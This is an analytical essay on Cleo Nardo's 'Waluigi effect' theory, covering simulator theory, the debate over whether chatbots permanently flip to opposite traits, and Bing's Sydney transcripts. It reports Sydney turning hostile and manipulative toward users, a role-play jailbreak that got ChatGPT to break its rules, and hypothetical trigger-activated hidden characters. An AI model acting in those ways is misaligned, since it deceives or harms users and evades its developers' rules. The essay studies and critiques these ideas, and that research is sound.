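# The Waluigi effect: Cleo Nardo's account of chatbots as characters in fiction

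## Language models, characters and Bing's chatbot before March 2023

The Waluigi effect is a supposed tendency of chatbots in which training a language model to have a trait, such as politeness, makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Cleo Nardo gave the idea its fullest statement in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published at the start of March 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. Nardo treats a chatbot as a character in a text. In this account, developers build up a polite and honest character, but the model's training text includes a vast amount of fiction, so it continues the story the way stories often go and the character turns out not to be really polite or honest.

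People who argue about the effect tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the characters in a model's training text shape how a chatbot behaves. The second, which is stronger, is that training for a trait makes its opposite easier to elicit. The third, stronger still, is that once a chatbot turns to the opposite trait, the change is permanent. A reader could accept the first claim and reject the other two. All three rest on the same picture of what a language model does.

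### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the early models in OpenAI's GPT series had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Developers train the model on existing text, much of it from the internet. At each position in the text, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. To generate text with a base model, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result.

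This procedure does not reward truth. Asked for the capital of France, the model will probably continue with "Paris", because correct answers often follow questions on the internet. But *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* points out that incorrect answers often follow questions too. On many pages, the question of which colour angers a bull is followed by "red", a popular misconception, and in a joke book "What is brown and sticky?" is followed by "a stick". Nardo argues that more data and computing power would not remove such errors, since a perfect model of the internet would reproduce the internet's usual wrong answers along with its right ones.

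The best prediction depends on what kind of document the text comes from, which is rarely stated. The same question is likely to be followed by different text in an encyclopaedia than in a fantasy novel. A base model must in effect infer the genre from the wording. If the wording fits several genres, the model spreads its probabilities over the likely continuations in each. More text usually narrows the range of plausible genres.

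More text helps only up to a point, because a model can take into account only a fixed number of recent tokens, called its context window. Nardo discussed this limit in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a follow-up post of 20 March 2023. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, which then has no further effect. If a 2,048-token window contains only zeros, the model will almost certainly produce another zero. Its input after five thousand zeros is exactly the same as after 2,048, and so are its probabilities. Later models have windows hundreds of times as long, but the same principle applies to any window of fixed size.

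### From base model to chatbot

A base model makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, as in a list, instead of answering it. Developers therefore turn it into a chatbot through further training, called post-training.

In 2023 the best-known method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model chats with human evaluators, who score its replies for the properties the developer wants, such as honesty and harmlessness. A second model, the reward predictor, learns to reproduce these scores. The developer then adjusts the language model to make replies with high predicted scores more probable. Because the evaluators grade only the text they see, two models that write the same reply get the same score, even if they would behave very differently later. Much of Nardo's case against RLHF depends on this limitation.

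Developers can also place instructions ahead of the user's first message, where the user does not see them. This second method takes much less effort. It adds text to the context window, and the model predicts what follows as it would with any other text, with its internal numbers unchanged. Microsoft used both methods on Bing's chatbot, which makes it hard to say which of them caused what happened.

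### Simulator theory

Nardo took the underlying theory from Janus, a pseudonymous writer who set it out in September 2022. Scott Alexander explained the background in January 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Earlier writers on AI safety had expected advanced AI to come in a few types. An agent would pursue a goal, such as stopping global warming, without further instructions. A genie would carry out an order, such as writing an angry letter to the coal industry, and wait for the next one. An oracle would only answer questions. Janus argued that models like GPT are instead simulators, which imitate whatever might have produced the text so far. A simulator could imitate an agent in one document and a weather report in the next.

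The theory separates the model from the characters that appear in its output, which Janus called simulacra. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and a simulacrum to a person who lives under them. On this view, a character's wrong answer does not by itself show that the model couldn't produce the right one, just as a student's failed exam shows nothing about the laws of physics.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives a "quasi-formal" version. Imagine a very large collection of processes that could generate text. Some of them really have contributed to the internet, such as a chess game between Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Others never took place but are the sort of thing the model can continue anyway, such as a chess game between Carlsen and Queen Elizabeth II. Before any prompt arrives, each process has a prior weight, which depends on the training text, the design of the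 network and the training method. The prompt then changes the weights by something close to Bayes' rule:

weight of a process after the prompt ∝ prior weight × probability that the process gives to the prompt

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so after the multiplication one divides each result by the total of all the results to make the weights add up to one again.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose there are only two processes, transcripts of real customer service and stories about robots, and the transcripts start with four times the weight of the stories. The prompt is a line telling an assistant that it must never disagree. Such a line is rare in customer service transcripts but less so in stories about robots.

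| Process | Prior weight | Probability of the line | Product | Weight after the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service transcript | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 1/3 |
| Story about a robot | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 2/3 |

The developer wrote the sentence because they wanted an agreeable assistant, but it moved the odds from four to one in favour of the transcript to two to one in favour of the robot story.

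The model's prediction is then the weighted average of the predictions from each process. Suppose the assistant in a transcript accepts the rule 90 per cent of the time, and the robot in a story accepts it 30 per cent of the time. The model gives acceptance a probability of 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3, which is 0.5. Nardo calls this state a superposition and the weights amplitudes. The terms come from quantum physics, but these weights are ordinary probabilities, so they can't cancel one another out as quantum amplitudes can. A superposition here is a mixture, like a forecast that averages two weather models because the forecaster is unsure which to trust.

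The model's own output also counts as evidence, because each new token joins the text, so the weights can change without anyone typing anything. In the example, if the model randomly draws a refusal, the story's weight rises from 2/3 to 14/15. If it draws an acceptance, the weight falls to 2/5.

Nardo describes the updating as only roughly Bayesian, and concedes in the later post that a network with random internal numbers would not simulate anything, so the theory is a conjecture about what training happens to produce. It was also first a conjecture about base models. Applying it to a chatbot assumes that RLHF leaves the mixture more or less in place and only shifts the weights within it, which needs a separate argument.

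### The trouble with counting characters

In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo admits that a model's output does not determine which processes are in the mixture.

Nardo's example is a prompt in which Alice has tossed a coin a hundred times and the results are about to be listed. Suppose the model treats all sequences of heads and tails as equally likely except for two, which get extra probability. Several descriptions of the model then give exactly the same probabilities for what it will write. The natural one is a mixture of a fair coin, with a weight of about 90 per cent, and two trick coins that share the rest. Another is a single odd coin that behaves fairly about 90 per cent of the time. A third is a separate process for every possible sequence, each of which always prints that sequence. Nardo concludes that simulator theory, as it stands, is "either ill-defined, trivial, or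 arbitrary".

Nardo's argument of early March 2023 describes the chatbot as a mixture of a good character and a bad one, until the good one drops out. The same output also fits a story with a single character who is usually polite but stays hostile after turning hostile. If nothing in the model supports the first description over the second, the good character's disappearance reflects only the choice of description, which is a problem for the alarming conclusion Nardo draws from it.

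Nardo hoped to find a solution in quantum mechanics, where physicists have long argued over a similar question about how to divide up a state, but left it for later. The *Remarks* also consider a more modest answer, that the right description is whichever one helps people predict the model. If a model is writing a conversation between Caesar and Cicero, for example, one could ask a historian of the late Roman Republic what comes next. Nardo thinks this is good advice but wants a more objective answer.

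The modest answer may be enough. Experimenters can measure how likely a polite chatbot is to turn hostile after a given prompt without first deciding how many characters there are, because the probabilities of its output are the same under every description. But they would need some evidence from inside the model to treat "the waluigi was there all along" as a finding.

### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

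Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot, internally named Sydney, became hostile. When one user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, it replied that the film was not out yet because the year was still 2022. The user corrected it, and it demanded an apology. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

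Each of these conversations began with text that the user could not see. An essay in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces some of the hidden instructions behind Roose's conversation. According to these instructions, Sydney was the chat mode of Bing search and identified as "Bing Search", not as an assistant. The essay compares the chatbot to a performer in improvised comedy, where the first rule is to accept a partner's premise and add to it. On this view, Roose supplied much of the drama himself. This might explain why the chatbot declared its love at the end of a long and probing interview, but it explains less well how it treated the person who wanted cinema times.

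Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, published his own exchange with Sydney in his newsletter, Stratechery. He pressed the chatbot to repeat an answer that it had erased. It refused, saying it did not want to do harm or be harmed. Thompson then told it that he was adding a rule that it could not disagree with his statements. When he asked whether it understood, the chatbot immediately disagreed: "No, I do not understand."

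Bing's chatbot surprised safety researchers. In a LessWrong post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Evan Hubinger judged the examples of its behavior definitely worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules. He was mainly surprised by how bad the post-training appeared to be. He also raised what he called the scary hypothesis, that the chatbot used a newer and larger base model and that failures of this sort are harder to train out of larger models. Microsoft confirmed in March that the model was GPT-4, so he was right about the base model. This does not show that such failures are harder to train out of larger models, since hurried post-training would also explain the transcripts.

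Janus made a different suggestion on Twitter on 18 February, which Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* records. Forcing a character or a story to one extreme, Janus wrote, will often "invoke an opposing shadow", especially in a language model that has the restrictions in its prompt. The reasoning can be reconstructed from simulator theory, since a list of prohibitions is evidence about the sort of text it appears in. Authors seldom state that a character must never argue unless the character is inclined to, and fictional characters under such a rule usually come to resent it. A ban on disagreeing with users therefore raises the weight of texts about a resentful servant, much as the line about disagreement did in the robot story example.

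Sydney fits both this account and Hubinger's. To tell the two accounts apart, one would want to compare the same model with and without the hidden rules, but the public had only one version. In March, Nardo nevertheless cited the Sydney transcripts as evidence that a chatbot that has turned hostile does not change back.

### Where the name came from

Waluigi is a character in Nintendo's Mario video games who first appeared in *Mario Tennis* in 2000. He is a lanky troublemaker and the rival of Luigi, who is Mario's brother and one of the heroes. Waluigi's hat carries Luigi's letter L upside down. His partner Wario is Mario's rival, and Wario's name plays on *warui*, the Japanese word for "bad". Nardo borrows this contrast, using "luigi" for the well-behaved character that a developer wants and "waluigi" for its opposite, which often poses as the luigi.

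According to Know Your Meme, the earliest known use of "Waluigi Effect" for chatbots is in a Twitter thread that @kartographien posted on 20 February 2023. Janus used the phrase the same day in a comment on a discussion of Bing's chatbot. The Twitter thread offered "enantiodromia" as an alternative name, the psychiatrist Carl Jung's term for the tendency of things to turn into their opposites. The "shadow" in Janus's tweet is also Jung's term, and Nardo's post later used a quotation from Jung as its epigraph.

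Janus had stressed restrictions in the prompt, which work as evidence about the text, but the thread by @kartographien was about RLHF, which changes the model itself. @kartographien proposed that rewarding an assistant for good behaviour might also create a shadow assistant with the opposite properties. That is a much larger claim, because a developer can quickly delete a badly chosen rule from a prompt, while a flaw in the standard method of training chatbots would affect every product that uses it. @kartographien offered the idea tentatively, remarking that it was "early days".

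## What the post argued in March 2023

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* begins with a technique people often use to get accurate answers from a base model: starting the prompt with praise for the character who will answer. In its sample prompt, Alice is in the Bodleian Library in Oxford and has access to an online encyclopaedia. The prompt describes her as a smart, honest, helpful and harmless assistant, and Bob asks her for the capital of France. The praise helps because characters described this way tend to give correct answers in existing text.

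Nardo had seen prompts in the style of "Jane has 9000 IQ", which went on to give Jane perfect honesty and a computer of unlimited power. Nardo argues that Jane will make more mistakes than Alice, whose description is more modest. Nobody has an IQ of 9000, so the text is probably fiction, and geniuses in fiction are often geniuses in name only. The post quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's description of such a character. Other characters mention that he speaks a dozen languages, he beats a grandmaster at chess, and in a film he probably has a British accent, but he will still do something stupid whenever the plot requires it.

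Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose fact and fiction start with equal weight, Alice's modest praise is equally common in both, and Jane's praise is 100 times more common in fiction. Suppose also that a real expert answers some hard question correctly 98 per cent of the time and a fictional genius 60 per cent.

Nardo considers an obvious fix, which is to preface the story about Jane with a claim that it is definitely true. If such a claim is twice as common in factual text as in fiction, it halves the odds that the story is fiction.

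| Prompt | Odds of fiction to fact | Chance of fiction | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 to 1 | 50% | 79% |
| Jane | 100 to 1 | 99% | 60.4% |
| Jane with the preface | 50 to 1 | 98% | 60.7% |

The preface has almost no effect. It would have to be 100 times more common in factual text than in fiction to bring Jane level with Alice, and it might well be more common in fiction. The Coen brothers' film *Fargo* opens by insisting that it is true, though its story is largely invented, while encyclopaedias don't open that way.

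The post's remarks about what GPT-4 would do with Alice and Jane are also illustrations. Nardo reports no trial of either prompt, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 under that name until 14 March 2023, about two weeks after the post. One reader asked in the comments for a comparison of plain questions, plausible praise and absurd praise. Without that comparison, the claim that absurd praise backfires is a reasonable guess about base models.

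### "There is no outside-text"

Nardo explains the failed preface with a sentence from the philosopher Jacques Derrida's *Of Grammatology* (1967), "il n'y a pas de hors-texte", or "there is no outside-text". In Nardo's account, an outside-text is an unnumbered page in a printed book, such as a blurb or a preface, which readers must take as reliable. An author who puts a false sentence there is lying rather than writing fiction. Nardo takes Derrida to mean that the unnumbered pages are part of the text and as open to interpretation as the rest. The same applies to the sentence presenting Jane as trustworthy, because it is part of the prompt.

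This is a loose account of Derrida. In French publishing, an *hors-texte* is usually a plate, an illustration on a separate sheet between the numbered pages. Derrida's sentence comes from a discussion of how to read Rousseau, not of prefaces. He argues that a critic cannot use the real people in Rousseau's *Confessions* to settle what the book means, because the critic has access to them only through more signs. Gayatri Spivak's English version, "there is nothing outside the text", encouraged the idea that Derrida thought only words exist. Max Deutscher, in *“Il n’y a pas de hors-texte”—Once More*, calls Spivak's version a mistranslation, though he blames Derrida's wider argument for part of the distortion.

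Derrida's later explanation of the phrase suits Nardo's argument better. In *Limited Inc* (1988), he said it means there is nothing outside context. The same book reprints his paper "Signature Event Context", in which he writes that "there are only contexts without any center or absolute anchoring". Similarly, the effect of a sentence in a prompt depends on the sentences around it.

But a sentence can be clear without an absolute anchor. *Write, Rinse, Repeat*, a critical essay on Derrida's paper, gives the example of a waitress who says after her shift that her dogs are tired, meaning her feet. The owner of some elderly Weimaraners could use the same words, but that doesn't change what the waitress means. Prefaces work in the same way. The preface that did nothing for Jane would cut the chance of fiction from 50 to 33 per cent if it were placed in front of Alice's description.

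The literary theorist Gérard Genette studied prefaces and blurbs in *Seuils* (1987), translated as *Paratexts*. He treats them as thresholds that guide readers into a book, often with the author's authority, so Nardo is right that they have a special standing. But Nardo is wrong that readers must believe them. Laclos's novel *Dangerous Liaisons* (1782) opens with a publisher's note that doubts whether its letters are real, followed by an editor's preface that presents them as real, and both are part of the fiction. Nardo's practical conclusion doesn't depend on this theory, because a base model receives one sequence of tokens, and a sentence gains no authority by coming first.

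### Building an outside-text by training

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, asked in the comments whether training could supply what the preface lacks. A developer could invent a token that appears nowhere on the internet and put it before many training texts known to be true. The token would start with no meaning, and so no associations with liars or novelists, and the model would learn its meaning from the texts that follow it.

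Gao doubted that this meaning would extend to hard questions, such as whether a design for a tiny robot would kill everyone. The developer can only label texts that people can check. On those texts, "this is true" and "a careful person would believe this" fit the labels equally well, so the training cannot determine which meaning the token takes on. Gao connected this to eliciting latent knowledge, the research problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally even when human checkers would believe something else.

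Nardo had been considering a similar idea, and replied that if training could make a model treat some text as undoubtedly true, that would solve "a big chunk of the alignment problem". Developers could then describe a superhumanly capable and honest assistant and ask it their questions. Another commenter worried that a switch that overrides everything else in the prompt would work just as well for someone who wanted a malicious character.

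Chat models already have a partial outside-text. Developers use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and ChatGPT's software removed lookalikes of these tokens from users' messages so that a user could not forge the assistant's turn. The tokens identify the speaker but do not show that the speaker is telling the truth, and a user can still tell any story inside the user's turn.

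Nardo's argument applies to prompts, but it would need something more to apply to training. In the formula from simulator theory, a preface only multiplies the existing weights, while training can change those weights. As one commenter pointed out, a developer could train a model to print "The cat sat on the mat" whatever the prompt.

### Rules and the people who break them

Nardo defines the Waluigi effect in terms of training, but the post's main example of it is also a prompt, meant to produce a chatbot that hates croissants. In the prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees, saying "Boo France." She tells him that he loves bacon and eggs, and he replies that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot. The prompt ends with the user's question, which Bob must answer.

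Nardo gives three explanations of why this might produce a croissant-lover, and regards them as three forms of the same explanation. The first, much like Janus's suggestion about Bing's hidden rules, is that rules usually appear in places where people break them. If the dialogue were the opening of a novel, a reader might guess that Bob lives under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast, that he secretly likes croissants, and that he will lead an uprising by the last chapter. Bob might also be a sincere croissant-hater in a romantic comedy or an advertisement, and the model's prediction combines all these possibilities.

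Nardo later added examples from outside fiction. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody there has been discussing them, and a country with laws against motorbike gangs probably has motorbike gangs. A model that learns this pattern could apply it to a rule it has never seen.

The pattern is real, but the size of the effect depends on what would have happened without the rule. Suppose one forum in 100,000 discusses pink elephants, but one in 50 does among forums with a rule against it. A forum with the rule is then 2,000 times as likely as the average forum to discuss pink elephants, although 98 per cent of forums with the rule never do.

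Croissants are a poor example for Nardo's purpose, because most people have nothing against them. A Bob with no script might praise croissants 80 per cent of the time when asked. If the scripted Bob has even odds of being a secret rebel, rebels admit their tastes 20 per cent of the time, and sincere haters praise croissants 1 per cent of the time, then the scripted Bob praises croissants 10.5 per cent of the time. The script makes praise much rarer, even though it introduces a possible rebel. The argument is more promising when the forbidden behaviour would hardly ever occur without the script, such as a search engine arguing with people about what year it is.

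### Short descriptions and probable ones

Nardo's second explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of *x*. The conditional complexity K(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* given *x* as input. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength. ChatGPT's list might begin with polite +0.8, politically liberal +0.4, racist −0.7, smart +0.3 and deceitful −0.2. Defining politeness takes a lot of information, but a plus or minus sign takes only one bit.

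Suppose each of the five traits takes 1,000 bits to define. Describing either the luigi or the waluigi from nothing then takes a little over 5,000 bits. Someone who already has the luigi can get the waluigi by adding an instruction to reverse the signs, perhaps 20 bits long. In symbols, K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi), where ≪ means "is much less than". Nardo concludes that once developers have specified the luigi, specifying its opposite takes very little additional information.

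Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected that complexity depends on the language of the description. He argued that the natural choice for a language model is the language of prompts, with complexity measured by the prompt's length in tokens. A prompt that opens a line of dialogue for Captain Picard, the starship captain in *Star Trek*, takes four tokens, two for Picard and two to show that he is about to speak. "Evil Captain Picard" takes five. The word "evil" makes up a fifth of that prompt, or a third without the dialogue marks, which is far from negligible. A Picard who is secretly a Romulan infiltrator takes 17 tokens, most of which describe his disloyalty.

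The infiltrator is the stronger example against Nardo, because many waluigis are supposed to pose as luigis. "Evil Captain Picard" is weaker, because describing the villain still takes only one extra token. Pope's count also treats "Picard" as a short description, which it is only because the model has already learned about him from a large amount of text.

The bigger problem is that a character with a short description isn't necessarily a probable one. Given someone's full address, "the house across the road" takes only five words, but letters addressed to the first house seldom reach the second. The complexity argument also doesn't single out the opposite character. Five traits, each with two possible signs, allow 32 combinations, and a polite, honest and stupid assistant is as easy to specify as one with every sign reversed. Reversing every sign in Nardo's list would produce a rude, deceitful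 racist who is also stupid, and therefore unlikely to be a mastermind.

Nardo recognised part of this problem and suggested that the relevant quantity inside a model is "semiotic complexity", the negative logarithm of the model's own prior probability for a character. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a LessWrong post of September 2023, restates the claim in these terms as S(waluigi | luigi) ≪ S(waluigi). This makes the complexity relevant to what the model will write, but a low S(waluigi | luigi) just means that the waluigi is probable given the luigi, which is what the argument had to prove. Nardo expected the two measures to agree up to a constant, but admitted that the constant might spoil the explanation, as it easily could when descriptions are as short as a prompt.

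Length matters to a user who is trying to get the opposite character, because writing "be the opposite of your usual self" takes less work than defining rudeness from scratch. But a base model has already learned what politeness and rudeness are, so post-training may not have made the user's task any easier.

### Heroes and their enemies

The third explanation comes from structuralist narratology, the study of patterns that recur across plots. Nardo compares a plot to a sentence, with narremes, the smallest units of story, corresponding to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a sentence. Narremes combine into tropes, and tropes into plots. Nardo's "half-joking" definition of a large language model is a structural narratologist, since predicting the next part of a story requires knowing how stories go.

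One of the most common tropes is the antagonist, who often reverses the hero's traits. In Disney's *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, enjoy simple pleasures and want a family. Then Cruella De Vil arrives. She hates dogs, wants money and fur, and has no children. Nardo calls her the couple's waluigi, and says that nobody would expect such a person out of nowhere, but that she is easy to predict once viewers have met Roger and Anita.

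However, Roger does not turn into Cruella, and the film never suggests that he was Cruella all along. If a chat between a kind assistant and a user followed this trope, the user would be the villain. Nardo needs a story in which the good character is an impostor, and the antagonist trope alone does not provide one.

Older narratology has a closer match. Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist, argued in *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928) that the fairy tales he studied share a sequence of 31 kinds of event and a small set of roles. These roles include the villain and the false hero, who claims the hero's reward until someone exposes him. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss later analysed myths through opposed pairs, such as raw and cooked. His approach is the nearest ancestor of the idea that a character is a set of reversible signs. A. J. Greimas, a linguist, reduced Propp's roles to a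 few abstract ones, including a subject and an opponent. He also distinguished a term's contrary from its absence. Rude is the contrary of polite, while a curt answer may only lack politeness, so a chatbot that becomes curt has failed at its job without becoming a waluigi.

Bill Benzon, a scholar of literature and cognition who drew on Lévi-Strauss, contributed stories from ChatGPT. He gave it a fairy tale about a Princess Aurora and asked for a new story with a different hero. Replacing her with a Prince Henry changed little. When he named the hero "XP-708-DQ", ChatGPT made it a robot without being told to, moved the story to a distant galaxy and had aliens attack in spaceships. When he made the hero a giant chocolate milkshake, ChatGPT replaced the dragon with an erupting volcano whose heat melted everything in its path.

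These stories support Nardo's view that a chatbot's output follows the structure of fiction and that the hero affects the choice of enemy, but they don't support the idea that the enemy is the hero with opposite traits. Aliens are not the opposite of a robot, and a volcano is dangerous to a milkshake without being its opposite. Benzon's original tale also had a role for an enemy, and the hero did not turn out to be the villain in any of these examples.

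A commenter called skybrian thought the argument would be clearer without simulations and superpositions. Skybrian described the model as a "story-generator" and said that anything a story mentions may become important to the plot. If the author stresses that a character hates something, the character may well change his mind. Skybrian's example was *Green Eggs and Ham*, the Dr. Seuss book in which a character repeatedly refuses a dish, finally tries it and likes it. This explanation predicts the same reversal as the croissant story without assuming a secret rebel, since the Dr. Seuss character doesn't secretly like green eggs at the start.

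Gunnar Zarncke, another commenter, questioned how much stories matter, because much of a model's training text is real conversation, which does not follow plots. He suggested writing a prompt as a forum thread, and said this basically worked when he tried it, though he needed more practice. Nardo agreed that this format would give more weight to forum dialogue, but said that forums have waluigis too, if less cartoonish ones. Nardo added that a hostile user can do the reverse by writing in the style of fiction.

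On 2 March, Nardo told ChatGPT's character, Chad McCool, that the user belonged to a rebellion and had come to set him free. The character then made statements that OpenAI's rules forbade, which Nardo took as good evidence for simulator theory. A reader who tried a similar story got one forbidden answer, but the chatbot refused when other characters demanded a second proof of loyalty. Nardo's explanation was that two loyalty tests on one page, with no plot between them, do not read like ordinary fiction. That may be right, but Nardo offered it only after the attempt had failed, and a theory that can explain both success and failure afterwards gets little support from either.

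## The 2023 dispute over whether the turn is permanent and whether training worsens it

Nardo's three explanations concern where a waluigi might come from. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* then makes the bolder conjecture that waluigis are "attractor states" of a language model. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move into and stay in, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl.

Because a waluigi poses as a luigi, it might write almost anything a luigi would, but a luigi would never write some of the things a waluigi might. For example, a secret rebel can condemn croissants, but a sincere croissant-hater would never declare loyalty to the croissant. One such declaration therefore cuts the luigi's weight to zero, while no number of anti-croissant remarks does the same to the waluigi's. Since every token brings some chance of a declaration, Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation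 will end in what he calls the collapse, when the waluigi takes over, and that a single line of dialogue can make the change permanent.

### The arithmetic of a long conversation

Leo Gao replied that the conclusion does not follow. If there is a small chance of the turn at every token, the turn is certain to happen eventually only if that chance does not shrink too fast. Gao argued that it does shrink, because each well-behaved token is slightly more evidence for the luigi. He thought Nardo had in effect assumed that the luigi started with no weight.

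Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, supplied an example. The luigi always writes A. The waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two characters start with equal weight. By Bayes' rule, the waluigi's weight after *n* A's in a row is

(1/2 × 1/2ⁿ) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

The chance that the next token is B is half of this weight.

| Tokens so far, all A | Waluigi's weight | Chance that the next token is B | Chance of at least one B in that many tokens |
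|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 49.95% |

However long the conversation runs, the last column never passes 50 per cent, which is the weight the waluigi had at the start.

Nardo had argued that nothing a luigi is likely to do is very unlikely for a waluigi. In this example, that is true of single tokens but false of long runs. A luigi is certain to write a hundred A's in a row, while a waluigi does so about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Nardo also connected the asymmetry to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence, on average, one source's output provides against another source. The asymmetry is real. On average, the waluigi's output provides infinite evidence against the luigi, because a luigi can never write B. Each of the luigi's A's provides only one bit of evidence against the waluigi,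 but those bits soon add up over a long run.

The infinite likelihood ratio also depends on the assumption that the luigi never writes B. Suppose it instead writes B once in a thousand tokens. After ten A's, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in the luigi's favour. A single B is 500 times as likely from the waluigi, so it reduces those odds to about 2 to 1, still in the luigi's favour.

### Short memories and patient impostors

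Tom Shlomi pointed out that the conjecture might still hold because a model's context window is limited. A window of 10 tokens holds at most ten A's, so the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1025. The chance of a B stays at about 1 in 2,050 per token, and a B is eventually certain. Shlomi also assumed that a waluigi who has written one B has no reason to keep pretending and writes only B from then on. The window then fills with B's, and the luigi cannot return. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, defended the conjecture on the same grounds. Nardo's later *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* contains a similar toy model with one friendly and one unfriendly token, in which the text ends up entirely unfriendly whatever it began with.

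"Eventually" can be a very long time. With a window of 100 tokens, far shorter than GPT-4's maximum of 32,768, the waluigi's weight falls to about 1 in 10³⁰, and the average wait for a B is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ tokens. A model writing a million tokens a second would take millions of times the age of the universe to write that many.

Hebbar's waluigi is a poor liar, however, and a better one would turn sooner. If it slips by writing B only once in 100 tokens, a hundred A's are weak evidence against it, so in a 100-token window its weight stays at about 27 per cent and a B appears about once in 370 tokens. In a window of 2,048 tokens, the same waluigi would take about 87 billion tokens to slip, but one that slipped once in 2,000 tokens would take only about 7,600. Shlomi's repair is therefore plausible for a waluigi whose slips are about as rare as the window is long. Nobody in the discussion explained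 why fiction would contain impostors that slip at that rate, or why they would slip less often whenever a developer lengthened the window.

Commenters on the *Remarks* also doubted that forgetting matters much in real products. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, expected nearly all the interesting behaviour to happen before the window was full. Robert_AIZI noted that the software can keep the opening instructions and delete the text just after them, as he assumed ChatGPT's did. If those instructions contain something that guarantees a luigi, no amount of forgetting will make the waluigi appear. That assumes a prompt can guarantee a luigi, which Nardo denies in the argument about outside-text.

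Tomek Korbak, an AI researcher, disputed that the turn is permanent. He argued that a waluigi can always switch back, because a language model gives every token some probability. Nardo answered that a waluigi could never switch back at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. That is correct, but at that setting Hebbar's chatbot would never turn, because A is always more probable than B.

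Nardo conceded in these exchanges that the critics "might be right about the maths" and that the turn to a waluigi is not inevitable. A model can also get stuck repeating "the dog and the dog and", a loop that is just as hard to escape but involves no villainous character. The *Remarks* add that waluigis are not the most likely trap.

Nardo still defended a different kind of waluigi, one that behaves perfectly until it meets its own trigger phrase. On this view, training has already removed the characters who slip at random. Good behaviour is no evidence against the characters that remain, so Gao's objection no longer applies. The prediction that a long conversation will end badly no longer applies either, since nothing happens until somebody types the right words. This version is also hard to test, because until someone finds the phrase, a chatbot that contains such a character writes the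 same text as one that does not.

### Whether chatbots turn back

Nardo's observational evidence was the collection of Sydney transcripts that Evan Hubinger had posted in February. Nardo wrote that the chatbot in these transcripts switches from polite to rude but never back, as in the quarrel over the *Avatar* film. Nardo argued that this happens because polite people are always polite, while rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite.

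This explanation fits the pattern badly. If rude people are sometimes polite, a rude Sydney should have had polite moments. Likewise, in Hebbar's example the luigi is gone for good after the first B, but half of the later tokens are still A. A permanent change of character produces permanently bad behaviour only if, as Shlomi also assumes, an exposed waluigi stops pretending.

The transcripts were also a poor sample. People posted conversations because they had gone wrong, and had little reason to continue them until the chatbot behaved normally again. Sometimes the chatbot tried to end the conversation, as when it told Ben Thompson that it was ending theirs and would block and report him. Two readers of Nardo's post, Aaron Scher and Quintin Pope, reported chatbots that returned to normal after behaving badly. A few such cases are enough to refute the claim that chatbots never return to normal,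 but not to establish how often they do.

Sydney's outbursts also came too early for the repaired version of the conjecture. The argument about cinema times for *Avatar* took only a few messages, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion remarked that waluigis seemed to appear sooner than the context window could explain. Another had never seen a turn happen and suspected that the quick examples were cherry-picked. *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*, an essay written the day after Thompson published his exchange, argues that a GPT model's behaviour changes as the conversation approaches the size of the window, because the model starts to lose the earlier text. Such forgetting might have contributed to Sydney's behaviour in Kevin Roose's very long conversation, with no need for a hidden waluigi, but it can't explain the *Avatar* argument, which was too short to fill the window.

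Fiction does not clearly support a one-way turn either. Zachary Witten pointed out that stories also contain redemptions and good characters who pose as bad ones. Darth Vader turns against the Emperor at the end of *Return of the Jedi*, and an undercover police officer may spend most of a film acting like a gangster. The undercover officer is the stronger counterexample to Nardo's argument because he shows that a good character can say a hostile line, so such a line lowers the luigi's weight without reducing it to zero.

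These tropes may be rarer than the hidden villain, and several commenters thought a chatbot was more likely to turn bad than to turn back. One of them added that a chatbot that has turned bad needs a story that goes from good to bad to good, and that such stories are uncommon. But once the good beginning has dropped out of the context window, an ordinary redemption story is enough. So the forgetting that makes the turn more likely in Shlomi's version also makes the return more likely.

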